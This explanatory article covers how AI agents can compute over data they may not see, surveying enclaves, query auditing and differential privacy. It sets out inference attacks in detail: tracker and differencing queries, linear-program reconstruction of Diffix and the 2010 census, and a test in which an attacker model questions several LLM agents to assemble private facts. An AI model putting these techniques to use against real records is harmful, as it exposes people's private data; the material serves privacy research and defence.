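# Letting AI agents compute over data they are not allowed to see

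## What does it mean to compute over data one may not see?

Privacy-preserving computation means getting results from data without giving the data to whoever wants the results. Statistical offices do a version of this when they publish a census table. The public learns how many people live in a town and what they earn on average, but nobody outside the office reads the forms. The same approach appeals to anyone who keeps useful but sensitive records, such as medical files, chat logs or payrolls. Increasingly, AI agents are the ones requesting results. A data holder may want an agent's analysis without letting the agent, or the company that runs it, read any of the records.

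Suppose a hospital keeps records on 1,000 patients. Each record lists the patient's age, occupation, home district, drugs taken, number of nights stayed, and whether the patient was diagnosed with a condition most people would keep private. A research group outside the hospital suspects that one of the drugs is associated with longer stays, and it uses an AI agent to find out. One of the patients, Dana, is the only 34-year-old dentist from district 7 in the records.

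The patients are the people in the data, and a leak hurts them first. The hospital is the data holder, which keeps the private data and is responsible for it. The research group and its agent are both requesters, a term for any person, organisation or AI agent that wants a result but is not allowed to see the records. The operator runs the machines that do the computation. It may be the hospital's own IT department. If it is a cloud company, the hospital has two outsiders to worry about, the research group and the cloud company.

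An AI agent here is a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) that can plan, write code and call tools over many steps. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in such systems, describes a loop in which the model reasons about its goal, takes a step, checks the result and repeats until it has finished. On the drug question, an agent might look up the column names, write a query, get an error, fix it, compare the two groups of patients, find that one group is older, and query again. No one has to read any of this as it happens. The survey notes that the more autonomous an agent is, the more data stores it touches and the less of its work the user can observe.

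An agent's parts can also run in different places. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) distinguishes the model, which often runs on a remote company's servers, from the harness, the software that connects the model to its prompts and tools and often runs on the user's own machine. This distinction is easy to overlook when a vendor offers a "local" agent. If the hospital installs a harness on its own computers but the harness sends each retrieved row to a model elsewhere, the records still leave the hospital.

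### Outside the boundary or inside it

There are two basic ways to arrange the work. The agent can stay outside the data holder's protected boundary and send in queries or code. Or a model can read the records inside the boundary, and only its result leaves.

Researchers were sending code to run on data they could not see before AI agents existed. Pawlak, Sulejmani and Cabot (2026), in *Metadata-Driven AI*, point to DataSHIELD, a system that runs epidemiologists' commands where each group of patients' data is stored and returns only aggregate results. Other research services give researchers random dummy data with the same structure as the real records. Researchers write code against the dummy data and submit it, the service runs it on the real records, and they receive the output after a check for identifying information. Pawlak and colleagues keep this structure but have a language model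 write the code from a description of the data.

Dahl (2026), in *A Data-Isolated Agent Harness for Analytical Workflows*, describes a system in which models plan an analysis of a database without seeing its rows. One model turns the user's request into a precise task. Another tries out tool calls on an empty database that has the approved tables and columns of the real one. Once it finds a sequence that works, the harness discards the failed and unused steps and saves the rest as a fixed pipeline. The pipeline then runs on the real data with no model involved, and even the error messages stay local. Dahl tested this on a collection of personal chess games. In one task, the model made 14 tool calls, the harness kept ten of them, and the resulting pipeline produced a dataset of 3,064 rows without passing any of the rows to a model.

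Mistakes are harder to catch when the model cannot see the data. A query that joins two tables can appear to work when both are empty but count the same patient several times when they are full, so Dahl recommends small public test cases with known answers. The separation is also incomplete. Column names show what an organisation records about people, and the user, who does see the results, may let them shape the next request. If the hospital's analyst looks at the first table and then asks the model for a version without the dentists, the model's provider can guess that something about the dentists stood out. Dahl concedes that such follow-ups could let the provider infer private information.

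Dahl's design is stricter than the research group would like, because the data holder keeps the results as well as the data. An outside agent that receives answers learns from each one and can use what it learns to choose its next question.

Anthropic (2026), the company that makes Claude, ran a pilot in which Claude read data that the researchers could not see. Three outside research groups, at Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation organisation METR, studied roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude without reading any of them. A researcher writes a question, such as what type of guidance the person is asking for. Claude answers it for every conversation, and the researcher sees only the resulting categories and the percentage of conversations in each. This is a large improvement over fixed database queries, because a model can classify free text that has no columns to query. However, a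 badly worded question sorts conversations into misleading categories, and no outside researcher can open a conversation to check. The groups first tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats, but some questions that worked there did not work as intended on real Claude conversations.

The two arrangements suit different levels of sensitivity. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes markets in which AI agents buy access to research data. An outside agent may upload a query script to a protected machine and take away summaries. For health records and genomes, the proposal favours having the outside agent negotiate a well-defined task with the data holder's own certified agent, which then does the work inside. *AgentCrypt* (2025) reduces the same idea to a two-agent protocol in which one agent computes a function on its data and sends the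 other the result.

Real data holders can be more cautious than either proposal. UK LLC, which runs a protected research environment for British health and population studies, lets researchers use AI methods inside it, but its policy as of May 2026 forbids them to bring in a pre-trained model or take any model out. The research group therefore could not use its language model inside the environment.

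### Input privacy and output privacy

Both arrangements settle who reads the records, but not what the result reveals. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) offers the clearest vocabulary for separating these two questions. It uses the term "structured transparency" for an old aim, which is to allow the wanted uses of information without the unwanted ones. A system achieves this to the extent that it enforces rules, fixed in advance, about who may know what, when they may know it, and what they may do with it. The paper divides the problem into five parts. Three concern trust and control: whether the inputs are genuine, whether the computation ran as agreed, and who may change the rules. The other two are input privacy and output privacy.

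Input privacy means that someone can process information without being able to read it. Output privacy means that someone can read the result without being able to work out further facts about the input. Trask and colleagues illustrate the difference with a letter. A sealed envelope provides input privacy by keeping the postal service from reading the letter. It doesn't provide output privacy, because the recipient may still deduce from the letter something the writer meant to leave out.

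Input privacy and output privacy can each hold without the other. A guide for statistical offices by the United Nations (2023) describes how the Boston Women's Workforce Council measures the wage gap in greater Boston. More than 100 employers each fill in a spreadsheet of over 600 cells of payroll and demographic data. Software splits every figure into shares that mean nothing alone and divides them between the council and a team at Boston University, so the council cannot see any single employer's numbers. The council receives the sum of each cell across all employers. Input privacy holds, but the cryptography does not limit what a sum reveals. If only one employer had anyone in a given category, the sum would be that employer's figure, and if that employer had only one such worker, it would be that worker's salary. Having 100 employers makes this less likely but does not rule it out. Ricciato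 (2023), of the EU's statistical office Eurostat, describes input-privacy technologies as computing "the exact predefined output". That exactness makes them attractive, but it is also why they need to be combined with protection for the output.

The 2020 US census shows the reverse. The Census Bureau collected and processed people's answers in readable form, as it always has, so residents had no input privacy against the Bureau and had to trust it. The Bureau protected the published statistics with differential privacy, a method that adds random noise, to keep readers of the tables from working out individual answers.

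In the hospital example, suppose the research group's query runs on a machine that nobody, including the cloud company, can look into. The query asks what share of 34-year-old dentists in district 7 have the diagnosis. Dana is the only one, so the answer must be 0% or 100%, and anyone who sees it learns whether Dana has the diagnosis even though nobody has read Dana's record.

### Why removing names is not enough

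People can still be identified if the hospital deletes their names and shares the rest of the data. Dana's row would read "34, dentist, district 7, yes", and a neighbour or anyone with a public register of dentists could match it to Dana. An attacker's existing knowledge from other sources is called auxiliary information, and the hospital can neither list nor control it.

Dana's case is not so unusual. Suppose 1,000 patients span 70 ages, 50 occupations and 10 districts. There are 35,000 possible combinations, and if patients fell into them at random, about 97% would have a combination to themselves. Real patients cluster (many are retired 75-year-olds, for example), so the true share would be lower, but these three harmless-looking columns would still single out many people. The hospital could replace ages with age bands and districts with regions, but an analyst who wants to know whether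 age explains the longer stays needs the exact ages.

Trask and colleagues note that people with enough other information can sometimes reverse anonymisation, and that some data has no name column to delete. Removing the personal information from an MRI scan is hard to do without spoiling what a cancer researcher needs from it. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* calls traditional de-identification "increasingly inadequate" because machine learning models have shown potential to re-identify people in such datasets. Trask and colleagues also describe the copy problem, which is that once a recipient has a copy, the data holder has no further technical control over it. A file with the names removed therefore has to be safe against public registers published later as well as those available today.

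### Inference attacks

Keeping the table at home and answering only questions about it does away with the copy. It leaves the inference attack, in which the attacker works out a protected fact from answers that were each allowed. The common kinds are these:

- Differencing subtracts one permitted answer from another. If 213 of all 1,000 patients have the diagnosis, and 212 of the 999 who are not 34-year-old dentists from district 7 have it, then Dana has it.
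- Reconstruction treats many totals and averages as equations and solves them together, which can recover much of the table.
- Membership inference establishes whether Dana's record is in the table at all, a revealing fact if the table belongs to, say, an addiction clinic.
- Attribute inference starts from what the attacker knows about Dana, such as age and job, and works out a field the attacker does not know.
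- Linkage matches nameless records to named ones in another source through the fields they share, as with the register of dentists.

The kinds overlap, and a real attack may use several. Lahjouji and Colaco distinguish disclosures that appear only when someone combines two or more responses that each comply with policy. They consider this the risk most specific to agents and the one that step-by-step controls address least. In the differencing example, each count would look unremarkable to a reviewer who saw it alone.

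### Five mechanisms

Data holders have five main defences, and not all of them provide the same kind of privacy. A secure enclave is a hardware-isolated environment designed so that the machine's operator cannot read what is inside, so it provides input privacy. A trusted computation service is a party, human or machine, that both sides trust to compute on the data and return only the result. It keeps the records from the requester but may read them itself.

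The remaining three deal with outputs. Query auditing checks each new query against all earlier answers and refuses those that would reveal a protected fact. Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how far one person's data can change the probability of any output. The US standards agency NIST describes it as a technology that quantifies the privacy risk to individuals in a dataset. Output checking reviews results against disclosure rules before the results leave the protected environment.

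## How can totals and averages reveal one person's record?

The attacker learned Dana's diagnosis by subtracting the 212 diagnoses among the other 999 patients from the 213 among all 1,000. The same attack works on averages. If the hospital gives the average number of nights stayed for both groups, the attacker can multiply each average by the size of its group, then subtract one total from the other to get the number of nights Dana stayed.

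The obvious fix is for the hospital to refuse any question about fewer than ten patients. It also has to refuse questions about more than 990, because a question that leaves out a few people reveals as much as a question about them. This rule blocks both the question about 34-year-old dentists from district 7 and the question about everyone except them.

### Getting round the size rule

Denning, Denning and Schwartz (1979) showed in *The Tracker* that a size rule gives little protection. An attacker can calculate the answer to a forbidden question by using a tracker, which is a group big enough to pass the rule. The simplest kind, which they credit to Jan Schlörer, splits the target's description in two. Suppose 104 patients live in district 7. The attacker asks how many of them have the diagnosis and learns that 22 do. The attacker then asks about the patients in district 7 who are not 34-year-old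 dentists, and learns that there are 103, of whom 21 have the diagnosis. Both groups are larger than ten, but they differ only by Dana, so the attacker knows that Dana has the diagnosis.

This individual tracker has to be built afresh for each target. Denning and colleagues added a general tracker, which works on everyone in the table. If the rule blocks groups smaller than k or larger than n − k, where n is the number of records, then any group of between 2k and n − 2k records will serve. For the hospital, that means any group of 20 to 980 patients. Say the attacker picks the 400 patients who take a certain drug, without knowing whether Dana is one of them, and asks two questions:

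- How many people have the diagnosis among those who take the drug, plus any 34-year-old dentists from district 7? The answer is 91.
- How many have it among those who do not take the drug, plus any 34-year-old dentists from district 7? The answer is 123.

The two groups count Dana twice and every other patient once. Their answers add up to 214, one more than the 213 diagnoses in the whole table, so Dana has the diagnosis. The same method works for sums of money. In the paper's example, a college has 12 members and one female computer science professor, Dodd. The men's salaries plus Dodd's come to $119,000, the women's come to $90,000, and the whole payroll is $194,000. The first two totals add up to $15,000 more than the payroll because they count Dodd's salary twice, so she earns $15,000.

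A stricter size rule does not solve the hospital's problem. General trackers can exist until the rule blocks groups of up to a quarter of the table, and a version with two nested groups can work until it blocks groups of up to a third. A rule that strict would make the hospital refuse most of the questions a researcher wants to ask. Trackers are also easy to find. Denning and colleagues cite Schlörer's result that, when the values in each column are equally common, often more than 99% of the possible groups are trackers, so an attacker can find one by guessing.

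They concluded that a database cannot keep every record secret while giving exact statistics on whatever groups people ask about.

### Why a little noise is not enough

The hospital could report 210 or 215 instead of 213 without harming any drug study, and the error would hide a difference of one patient. Dinur and Nissim (2003), in *Revealing information while preserving privacy*, worked out how much error is needed to protect the table against someone who asks many questions.

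They reduce the table to its secret column, numbering the patients from 1 to n and writing the diagnoses as a string of bits x₁, …, xₙ, with 1 for a patient who has the diagnosis and 0 otherwise. A query picks a subset of the patients, and its true answer is the sum of their bits. The hospital returns that sum with an error of at most E in either direction. The attacker tries to reconstruct the string from these answers.

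An attacker with unlimited time asks about every possible subset, then searches for a string of bits, c, that fits all the answers to within E. At least one such string exists, because the real column fits. The attacker cannot tell whether c is the real column, but every string that fits is close to it. For the group of patients whom c wrongly marks as diagnosed, the true total is 0, so the hospital's answer was at most E. The total according to c must be within E of that answer, so it is at most 2E. That total is the number of patients in the group, so c wrongly marks at most 2E patients as diagnosed. By the same reasoning, c misses at most 2E patients who are diagnosed, so it is wrong about at most 4E patients in all.

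With 1,000 patients and errors of up to 25, the attacker gets at least 900 of them right. Stopping this attack requires errors that grow in proportion to the size of the table, which makes even the largest counts unreliable.

The exhaustive attack shows what information the answers contain, but nobody can ask 2¹⁰⁰⁰ questions. The efficient attack is practical because it needs only on the order of n(log n)² random subsets. It recovers almost the whole column whenever the error is well below the square root of n.

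The square root comes from the way random errors cancel. Suppose a candidate string is wrong about 100 of the 1,000 patients, with 50 mistakes in each direction. A random subset includes about half of each kind. Most of these mistakes cancel, but the candidate's total is still typically off by about 5, which is half the square root of 100. Whenever the total is off by more than 2E, the hospital's answer rules the candidate out. If E is 2, that happens for about 37% of random queries. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates, but each query removes such a large share of the bad ones that after 2,000 queries, almost certainly every string that is wrong about 100 or more patients has been ruled out. If E is 5, about 20,000 queries are enough. If E is 16, about half the square root of 1,000, the same calculation gives tens of trillions of queries.

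Checking the candidates one at a time would still take far too long, so the attacker lets each patient's value be any number from 0 to 1. If the hospital's answer for a subset is a, the values in that subset must add up to between a − E and a + E. Finding numbers that satisfy thousands of these inequalities is a linear program, a type of problem that ordinary software solves quickly. Rounding each number to 0 or 1 gives the reconstructed column.

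How much the protective noise distorts a count depends on the size of the table and of the count. For 1,000 patients, noise equal to the square root of the number of patients is about 32, which is a 15% error on a count of 213. For a million patients it is 1,000, which is less than half a percent of a count of 213,000 but larger than a count of a few hundred. Differential privacy, which has its own section below, adjusts the noise to the questions asked.

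### An attack on a commercial system

For years a company could dismiss this as only theory. Cohen and Nissim (2018), in *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice*, tested the theory on Diffix, a commercial system from Aircloak. Diffix let analysts run unlimited counting queries on a sensitive database. It added a little random noise to each answer, with more for each condition in the query. It also suppressed small counts and banned many operations, including "or". Aircloak reported that the French data protection authority had found that Diffix met the European legal standard for anonymity. Between December 2017 and May 2018, the company offered up to $5,000 for successful attacks.

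Cohen and Nissim wanted to learn which of 827 real loans from a Czech bank had a particular status. They knew the clients' identification numbers and needed to ask about random subsets of them. Listing the members of a subset takes many conditions, and Diffix would have added enough noise to hide the answer. They instead used a formula to select each subset. Each query multiplied the client number by a small prime, raised the result to a fractional power, and included the client if a certain digit passed a test. This made the selection random enough while keeping the query short.

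They asked 3,500 such queries about a range of client numbers containing 73 loans. The noise had a standard deviation of 4, so most answers were within about 4 of the truth. Because this noise has no fixed maximum, they used a linear program to find the column with the smallest total discrepancy from the answers. The attack correctly recovered the status of all 73 loans, and of every loan when they repeated it on ranges of 110, 130 and 142 loans.

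These are small groups, and 3,500 queries is a lot to write by hand, though not for a script. It was also more than the attack needed. In simulations with 100 records and the same noise, about 1,150 queries gave 95% accuracy and about 2,050 gave 99%. A laptop solved each simulated program in under four seconds. The attack depended on knowing the client numbers, but a further simulation suggested that an attacker could find those too. Among 100 possible numbers, the simulated attack identified 11 of the 12 in use and did not wrongly flag any others.

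Aircloak said it had fixed the weakness, but Cohen and Nissim had not examined the fix when they wrote. *Diffix Elm* (2022) describes a later version in which analysts can no longer specify which individuals enter an answer. The paper still has to consider a variant in which the attacker selects people by fragments of a randomly assigned text identifier. Blocking one way of selecting random subsets does not block every other way, and tools such as QuerySnout now search for attacks automatically.

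### Rebuilding the 2010 census

A statistical office is vulnerable in the same way even if nobody queries it, because it publishes the answers itself. The US Census Bureau released more than 150 billion statistics from the 2010 census. Its two protections were swapping the locations of some households before making any tables and relying on totals being less revealing than individual records. The individual records it released were only a 10% sample and named no area with fewer than 100,000 people, but its tables went down to the census block, which can contain a single person.

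In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) reconstructed individual records from 34 of the 180 published sets of tables. The Census Bureau's former chief scientist led the study. For one block in Yankton, South Dakota, one table shows a single resident, who is White, another shows that he is a man aged 25 to 29, and a third shows that he is not Hispanic. No table contains the full record, but anyone can assemble it by hand.

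For larger blocks, they wrote every published count as an equation and used a software solver to search for whole-number records that satisfy all the equations. Two of the tables give the exact number of men and women in each of 38 age groups, so only race and ethnicity remain to be worked out. In a block of 16 people in Jefferson County, Alabama, only one set of records fits.

They then measured how far any two solutions for a block could differ. Only one solution existed for 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, and an attacker can establish this from published data alone. The attacker then knows for certain what is in the Bureau's file after swapping, which differs slightly from what people wrote on their forms. Across the whole country, 91.9% of the reconstructed records matched the original responses on block, sex, age group, race and ethnicity. That fell to 46.6% when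 the exact year of age had to match.

The reconstructed records have no names. To add them, Abowd and colleagues matched the records by block, sex and age to a second file that had names, then read each person's race and ethnicity from the reconstructed record. When the second file was commercial marketing data from around 2010, much of which matched the census poorly, they got 166 million matches, of which 41.2% were right. When the second file had names, addresses and ages as accurate as the census itself, they got 268 million matches, of which 77.9% were right.

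### Is it better than guessing?

The Bureau cited early versions of these results when it redesigned its protections for 2020, and they have been controversial ever since. *Shots taken shots returned regarding the census motivation for using differential privacy* (2021) reports that Abowd called them "conclusive, indisputable, and alarming", while the demographers Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper argued that they were not. Ruggles and Van Riper simulated a random reconstruction from national statistics and found it about as effective as the Bureau's. In *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* (2022), Francis, who is also one of the designers of Diffix, made the comparison with real census data, guessing people's traits from the makeup of their block. If nearly everyone on a block is White, a guess that a given resident is White will usually be right.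 Francis calls this method a "non-attack" because it uses only the kind of inference that census tables exist to support. *Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures* (2024) reports Francis's conjecture that such guesses might account for all of the Bureau's success.

The critics are right about the national figures. Abowd and colleagues themselves compared the reconstruction with a guesser who assigns everyone the most common race and ethnicity on their block. With the commercial data, the guesser was right 45.9% of the time, more often than the reconstruction. With the accurate data, the guesser was right 76.6% of the time, only slightly less often than the reconstruction. A headline figure such as "208 million people correctly re-identified" is therefore a poor measure of how many people the tables exposed.

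The Bureau's defenders reply that the headline is the wrong test, because an inference breaches someone's confidentiality only if it depends on that person's own answers. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, 96.7% of residents identified as White alone in 2020, so anyone can guess a resident's race with some confidence, whether or not that resident filled in the form. Jarmin and colleagues (2023) had already made this distinction in response to other critics, in *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment*. To apply it, Abowd and colleagues looked at the 3.4 million people whose race or ethnicity differs from the most common one on their block, who are the only person there of their sex and age group, and whose block has only one possible reconstruction.

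| Method | Correct with commercial data | Correct with accurate data |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 95.4% | 95.2% |
| Guess the block's most common group | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Guess in proportion to the block's groups | 20.9% | 20.2% |

Even with accurate data, the attack matched only part of this group, 2.4 million people, and was right about 2.3 million of them. That is still enough to refute Francis's conjecture, because guessing from the neighbours could not produce these figures. The people exposed are those who stand out where they live, as Dana does in the hospital table.

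One remaining reservation is that an outsider can check that a reconstruction is unique, but needs another source of true answers, such as a small survey, to check that the inferred race is what the person reported. Another is that many people would not mind a stranger knowing their race. Abowd and colleagues answer that they chose race and ethnicity for illustration. They say other published tables could expose a same-sex marriage, an adopted child or more tenants than a lease allows, but they did not carry out that larger attack.

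In *When Privacy Protection Goes Wrong*, the fullest recent version of the critics' case, Ruggles (2024) also objects that the 2020 system deliberately adds error to every population statistic for every area smaller than a state. Abowd and colleagues ran the 2010 data through that system and repeated their attack. Its accuracy on the most exposed group fell from 95% to about 22%, close to proportional guessing. Swapping half of all households to new locations, a far more drastic version of the old method, only reduced it to about 76%. Abowd and colleagues maintain that the 2020 tables remain accurate enough for drawing electoral districts.

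A US government order of June 2026 bans the Census Bureau from using noise to protect published statistics. Wang (2026), in *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*, reports that the Bureau may publish less as a result. In *An American privacy emergency*, a protest co-signed by many other computer scientists, Dwork (2026) objects that the order returns the Bureau to techniques from the early 1970s and will mean less useful statistics, weaker protection or both. This follows from the reconstruction results, because without noise, the main way to prevent people's records from being worked out from detailed tables is to publish fewer tables.

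### Why no single answer is to blame

Denning and Schlorer, in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases*, describe innocuous statistics as containing "small vestiges" of the data behind them. One count rarely contains enough of these to identify anyone. The hospital's attacker can ask the tracker questions in any order, and whichever comes last reveals Dana's record, even though it would have been harmless if asked first. It makes even less sense to blame a single query in the Diffix attack, since the attacker could have dropped any one of the 3,500 and still recovered the table.

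A data holder therefore has to judge each new answer together with everything it has already released, including tables it published years earlier. Abowd and colleagues first ran their reconstruction with 32 sets of census tables, which determined the records of 82.9 million people. They then added two more sets, one counting each block's residents by race and the other counting its adults by race. Those two sets determined the records of another 14.3 million people.

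## Can a system refuse the dangerous queries?

Because the danger comes from combining answers, query auditing checks each new query against a log of earlier ones. Its main advantage is that the answers it does give are exact.

The simplest rule for refusing queries is a minimum group size, but attackers can get around it with trackers. A system can also limit how many patients any two queries share. *Security Control Method For Databases* (Adam and Wortmann, 1989) gives the minimum number of queries an attacker then needs as 1 + (K − 1)/r, where K is the smallest group allowed and r is the most patients two groups may share. With groups of ten that share at most one patient, that is ten queries, which a script can send in a second.

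The overlap limit also blocks ordinary research. The research group could ask about the patients who take the drug and then about those who do not, because the two queries have no patients in common. It could not then ask about the over-60s who take the drug, because the first query already included all of them.

### Auditing sums exactly

Let a, b and c be the number of nights that each of three patients stayed, where a is Dana's stay. The true values are 4, 7 and 9. (The size rule would block groups this small, but they keep the arithmetic short.) The requester asks for a + b, b + c and a + c, and gets 11, 16 and 13. Any two of these sums share only one patient. But a + b and a + c add up to 24, which counts Dana's stay twice and the others once. Subtracting b + c leaves 8, which is twice Dana's stay, so she stayed four nights.

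Audit Expert, a method that Chin and Özsoyoğlu published in 1982, catches this. It records each query as a row with a 1 for every patient in the group and a 0 for everyone else:

| Query | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| b + c | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| a + c | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A requester can add and subtract these rows and multiply them by constants, so the auditor does the same to check whether any combination has a single non-zero entry. Such a combination would let the requester calculate that patient's value. The rows for a + b and b + c have no such combination. If Dana had stayed one night longer, b one night less and c one night longer, both answers would be the same. With a + c included, adding the rows for a + b and a + c and subtracting the row for b + c gives 2, 0, 0. The auditor therefore answers a + b and b + c but refuses a + c.

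The work for each new query grows with the square of the number of records. That is about a million steps for the hospital's 1,000 patients, which a modern computer can handle easily, but 100 trillion for a register of ten million people.

The auditor can also give at most 999 answers that do not follow from earlier ones, because a thousand independent sums would determine all 1,000 records. *Towards Robustness in Query Auditing* (Nabar, Marthi and colleagues, 2006) found that a sum auditor on a large database nevertheless refuses few queries. But which queries it refuses depends on the order in which people ask them. The auditor would have answered a + c if someone had asked for it first, so a careless or malicious requester can use up answers that others need.

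Audit Expert only looks for values that a requester can calculate exactly. Li, Wang and colleagues (2002), in *Auditing Interval-Based Inference*, show that a requester can still narrow a value to a small range. Suppose models A and C of a product have combined sales of 200, and models A and B have combined sales of 4,200. These totals can't be combined to give the exact sales of any model, so Audit Expert would allow both answers. But sales cannot be negative, so A sold at most 200, and B sold between 4,000 and 4,200. To catch this, a system must calculate the lowest and highest possible value for every record, which takes two linear programs per record and far more computing time than Audit Expert's test.

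### When a refusal gives the answer away

Suppose the requester asks for the longest stay instead of a sum. The hospital answers that the maximum of a, b and c is 9. The requester then asks for the maximum of a and b. If that were also 9, the hospital could safely say so, because the requester could not tell which of the two stayed nine nights or whether c did too. But it is 7, and the requester could deduce from that answer that c is 9, so the auditor refuses. An auditor that works this way refuses only when the answer is below 9, so the requester learns from the refusal that c is 9.

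A single refusal can reveal several people's values. Shmatikov's lecture slides, *Query Auditing*, give an example from Kobbi Nissim in which three values add up to 15 and the auditor refuses to give their maximum. Only a maximum of 5 would reveal any of the values, so the refusal shows that all three are 5.

In 2005, Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim proposed a fix called simulatable auditing. The auditor decides whether to refuse a new query using only that query, the earlier queries and the answers it gave, not the records or the new query's true answer. The requester already has everything the auditor uses, so they could run the same procedure and predict each refusal. A refusal therefore carries no information about the records.

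A simulatable auditor considers every value that the maximum of a and b could take, given that the maximum of all three is 9. Some of those values would expose c, so it refuses, even if the true answer is 9 and harmless. It therefore withholds every safe answer to a query that could have had an unsafe one. For sums of numbers without known limits, it refuses no additional queries, because the row test already ignores the answers and uses only the zeros and ones. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* (2014) proposes an auditor for a mixture of sums, maximums, minimums and deviations whose refusals do not leak information either.

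### Why yes/no data is harder

The hospital's most sensitive column contains only ones and zeros, and this gives the attacker extra information. Take four patients, w, x, y and z, and three counts, adapted from Shmatikov's slides:

- There is one diagnosis among w, x and y.
- There is one diagnosis among y and z.
- There is one diagnosis among x and z.

The row test allows all three counts because no linear combination of them isolates a patient, yet together they reveal all four patients' statuses. Patients x and y must have the same status, because each adds up to one with z. If both had the diagnosis, the count for w, x and y would be at least two, but it is one. So neither has it, and w and z do.

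An auditor for this column has to check whether any patient's value is the same in every solution made of ones and zeros. *Auditing Boolean Attributes* (Kleinberg, Papadimitriou and Raghavan, 2000) proved that this is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Software can still solve many practical cases. Li and colleagues show that the problem becomes easy if every query covers a range of one ordered column, such as patients aged 40 to 49, but that restriction prevents researchers from selecting patients by drug as well as age.

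Kleinberg and colleagues also found a quick test that errs on the side of refusing. For each patient, it looks for another with the opposite diagnosis who appears in exactly the same queries. If every patient has such a counterpart, the answers determine nobody's diagnosis, because swapping the pair's diagnoses would leave every answer unchanged. But the test uses the real diagnoses, so its refusals may leak information about them.

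A simulatable auditor, which refuses whenever a possible answer would expose someone, must refuse every count, even the total for all 1,000 patients. The count for any group might equal the size of the group, which would show that everyone in it has the diagnosis. Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim also proposed a looser definition of a breach, under which answers may shift the probabilities of a person's possible values, but only slightly. To apply it, the auditor has to assume how the values are distributed before anyone asks a question.

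Dangerous queries are even harder to identify when agents submit programs instead of simple counts. Dwork and Roth (2014) point out in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* that if the query language is rich enough, there may be no procedure that always decides whether two queries form a differencing attack. The data holder would have to restrict what agents can ask before it could audit their queries.

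### Outside knowledge, new patients and pooled answers

Even a perfect auditor of the log would miss what the requester knows from elsewhere. The row test allows a + b, which returns 11, but patient b knows b's own stay was seven nights and can subtract it to get Dana's. If the hospital knew this, it could add a row for b to the log, and the auditor would then refuse a + b. But Dwork describes the sources of auxiliary information as "endlessly varied" in *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis*, and no hospital can add them all to the log.

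Adam and Wortmann report Denning's counterargument that an attacker must know exactly who is in each group to solve a system of sums, and that few users know that much. This was a fair point in 1989, but it is weaker now that an agent can search public registers. Cohen and Nissim's attack on Diffix needed only a list of client numbers.

Repeating a harmless query can also disclose a diagnosis when new patients arrive. If the hospital reports 213 diagnoses on Monday, admits one patient and reports 214 on Tuesday, the difference reveals the new patient's diagnosis. An auditor can treat the two days as different queries and refuse the second, or the hospital can wait until it has at least two changes to enter together, but either way researchers work with old figures.

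Requesters can also pool their answers. If three accounts each ask for one of a + b, b + c and a + c, and the auditor keeps a separate log for each account, it approves all three, and together the accounts can work out a, b and c. Adam and Wortmann thought collusion made auditing questionable in practice. The hospital could keep one log for everybody, but then the auditor would refuse some of the research group's queries because of what strangers had already asked. The same choice arises with privacy budgets, as a later section explains.

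### Language models as gatekeepers

A system can also judge what the requester is trying to do. Adam and Wortmann describe a 1983 proposal by McLeish to watch for statistical patterns in a user's queries that suggest an attack. A language model can go much further because it can read the request itself and consider why someone might want the answer.

*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) tests this in 119 invented scenarios that split information between several agents. In one, the first agent holds customers' names, the second their purchases and the third insurance claims. An attacker who questions all three can work out that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, is monitoring himself for one. The scenarios also include harmless facts that a requester can get only by combining answers in the same way, so an agent that refuses everything does badly.

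The attacker was Qwen3-32B, a fairly small open model. Patil and colleagues gave it a correct plan for each scenario, so that a failure to plan would not make the defences look better than they were. The defending agents used Qwen3-32B, Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5. In the baseline, they simply reasoned step by step about each question. There were two main defences:

- In the "theory of mind" defence, each agent estimates what the requester already knows and wants to find out, and blocks questions that would complete a private fact.
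- In the "collaborative consensus" defence, the agents share their logs of questions and answers and vote on each new question. A single vote to block is enough.

The agents in both defences also had a list of the sensitive combinations. The last column below gives the share of paired scenarios in which they protected the private fact and still allowed the harmless one.

| Defending model | Defence | Private fact protected | Harmless fact obtained | Both |
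|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Baseline | 31.1% | 68.9% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | Theory of mind | 88.8% | 57.1% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | Consensus | 86.5% | 70.2% | 52.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Baseline | 34.1% | 65.9% | 20.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Theory of mind | 96.6% | 52.9% | 50.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Consensus | 89.9% | 69.7% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | Baseline | 70.5% | 63.6% | 44.3% |
| GPT-5 | Theory of mind | 94.2% | 61.6% | 59.3% |
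| GPT-5 | Consensus | 88.0% | 66.3% | 57.8% |

Without a defence, the attacker learned at least part of the private fact in about two-thirds of cases against Qwen and Gemini, and in about 30% against GPT-5. Both defences cut this sharply. Guessing at the requester's aims also made the agents suspicious of harmless questions, but sharing logs did not. More capable models made better use of a log. When agents already had the list of sensitive combinations, adding their own past queries raised protection from 75.9% to 92.1% with GPT-5 but lowered it from 35.8% to 29.8% with Qwen.

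These are large improvements, but a defence that fails 10% of the time would still expose about 100 of the hospital's 1,000 patients if an attacker tried each of them once. The attacker in the tests was also weaker than two of the three defending models and followed a fixed plan. An agent that invented a new approach after each refusal would be a harder test.

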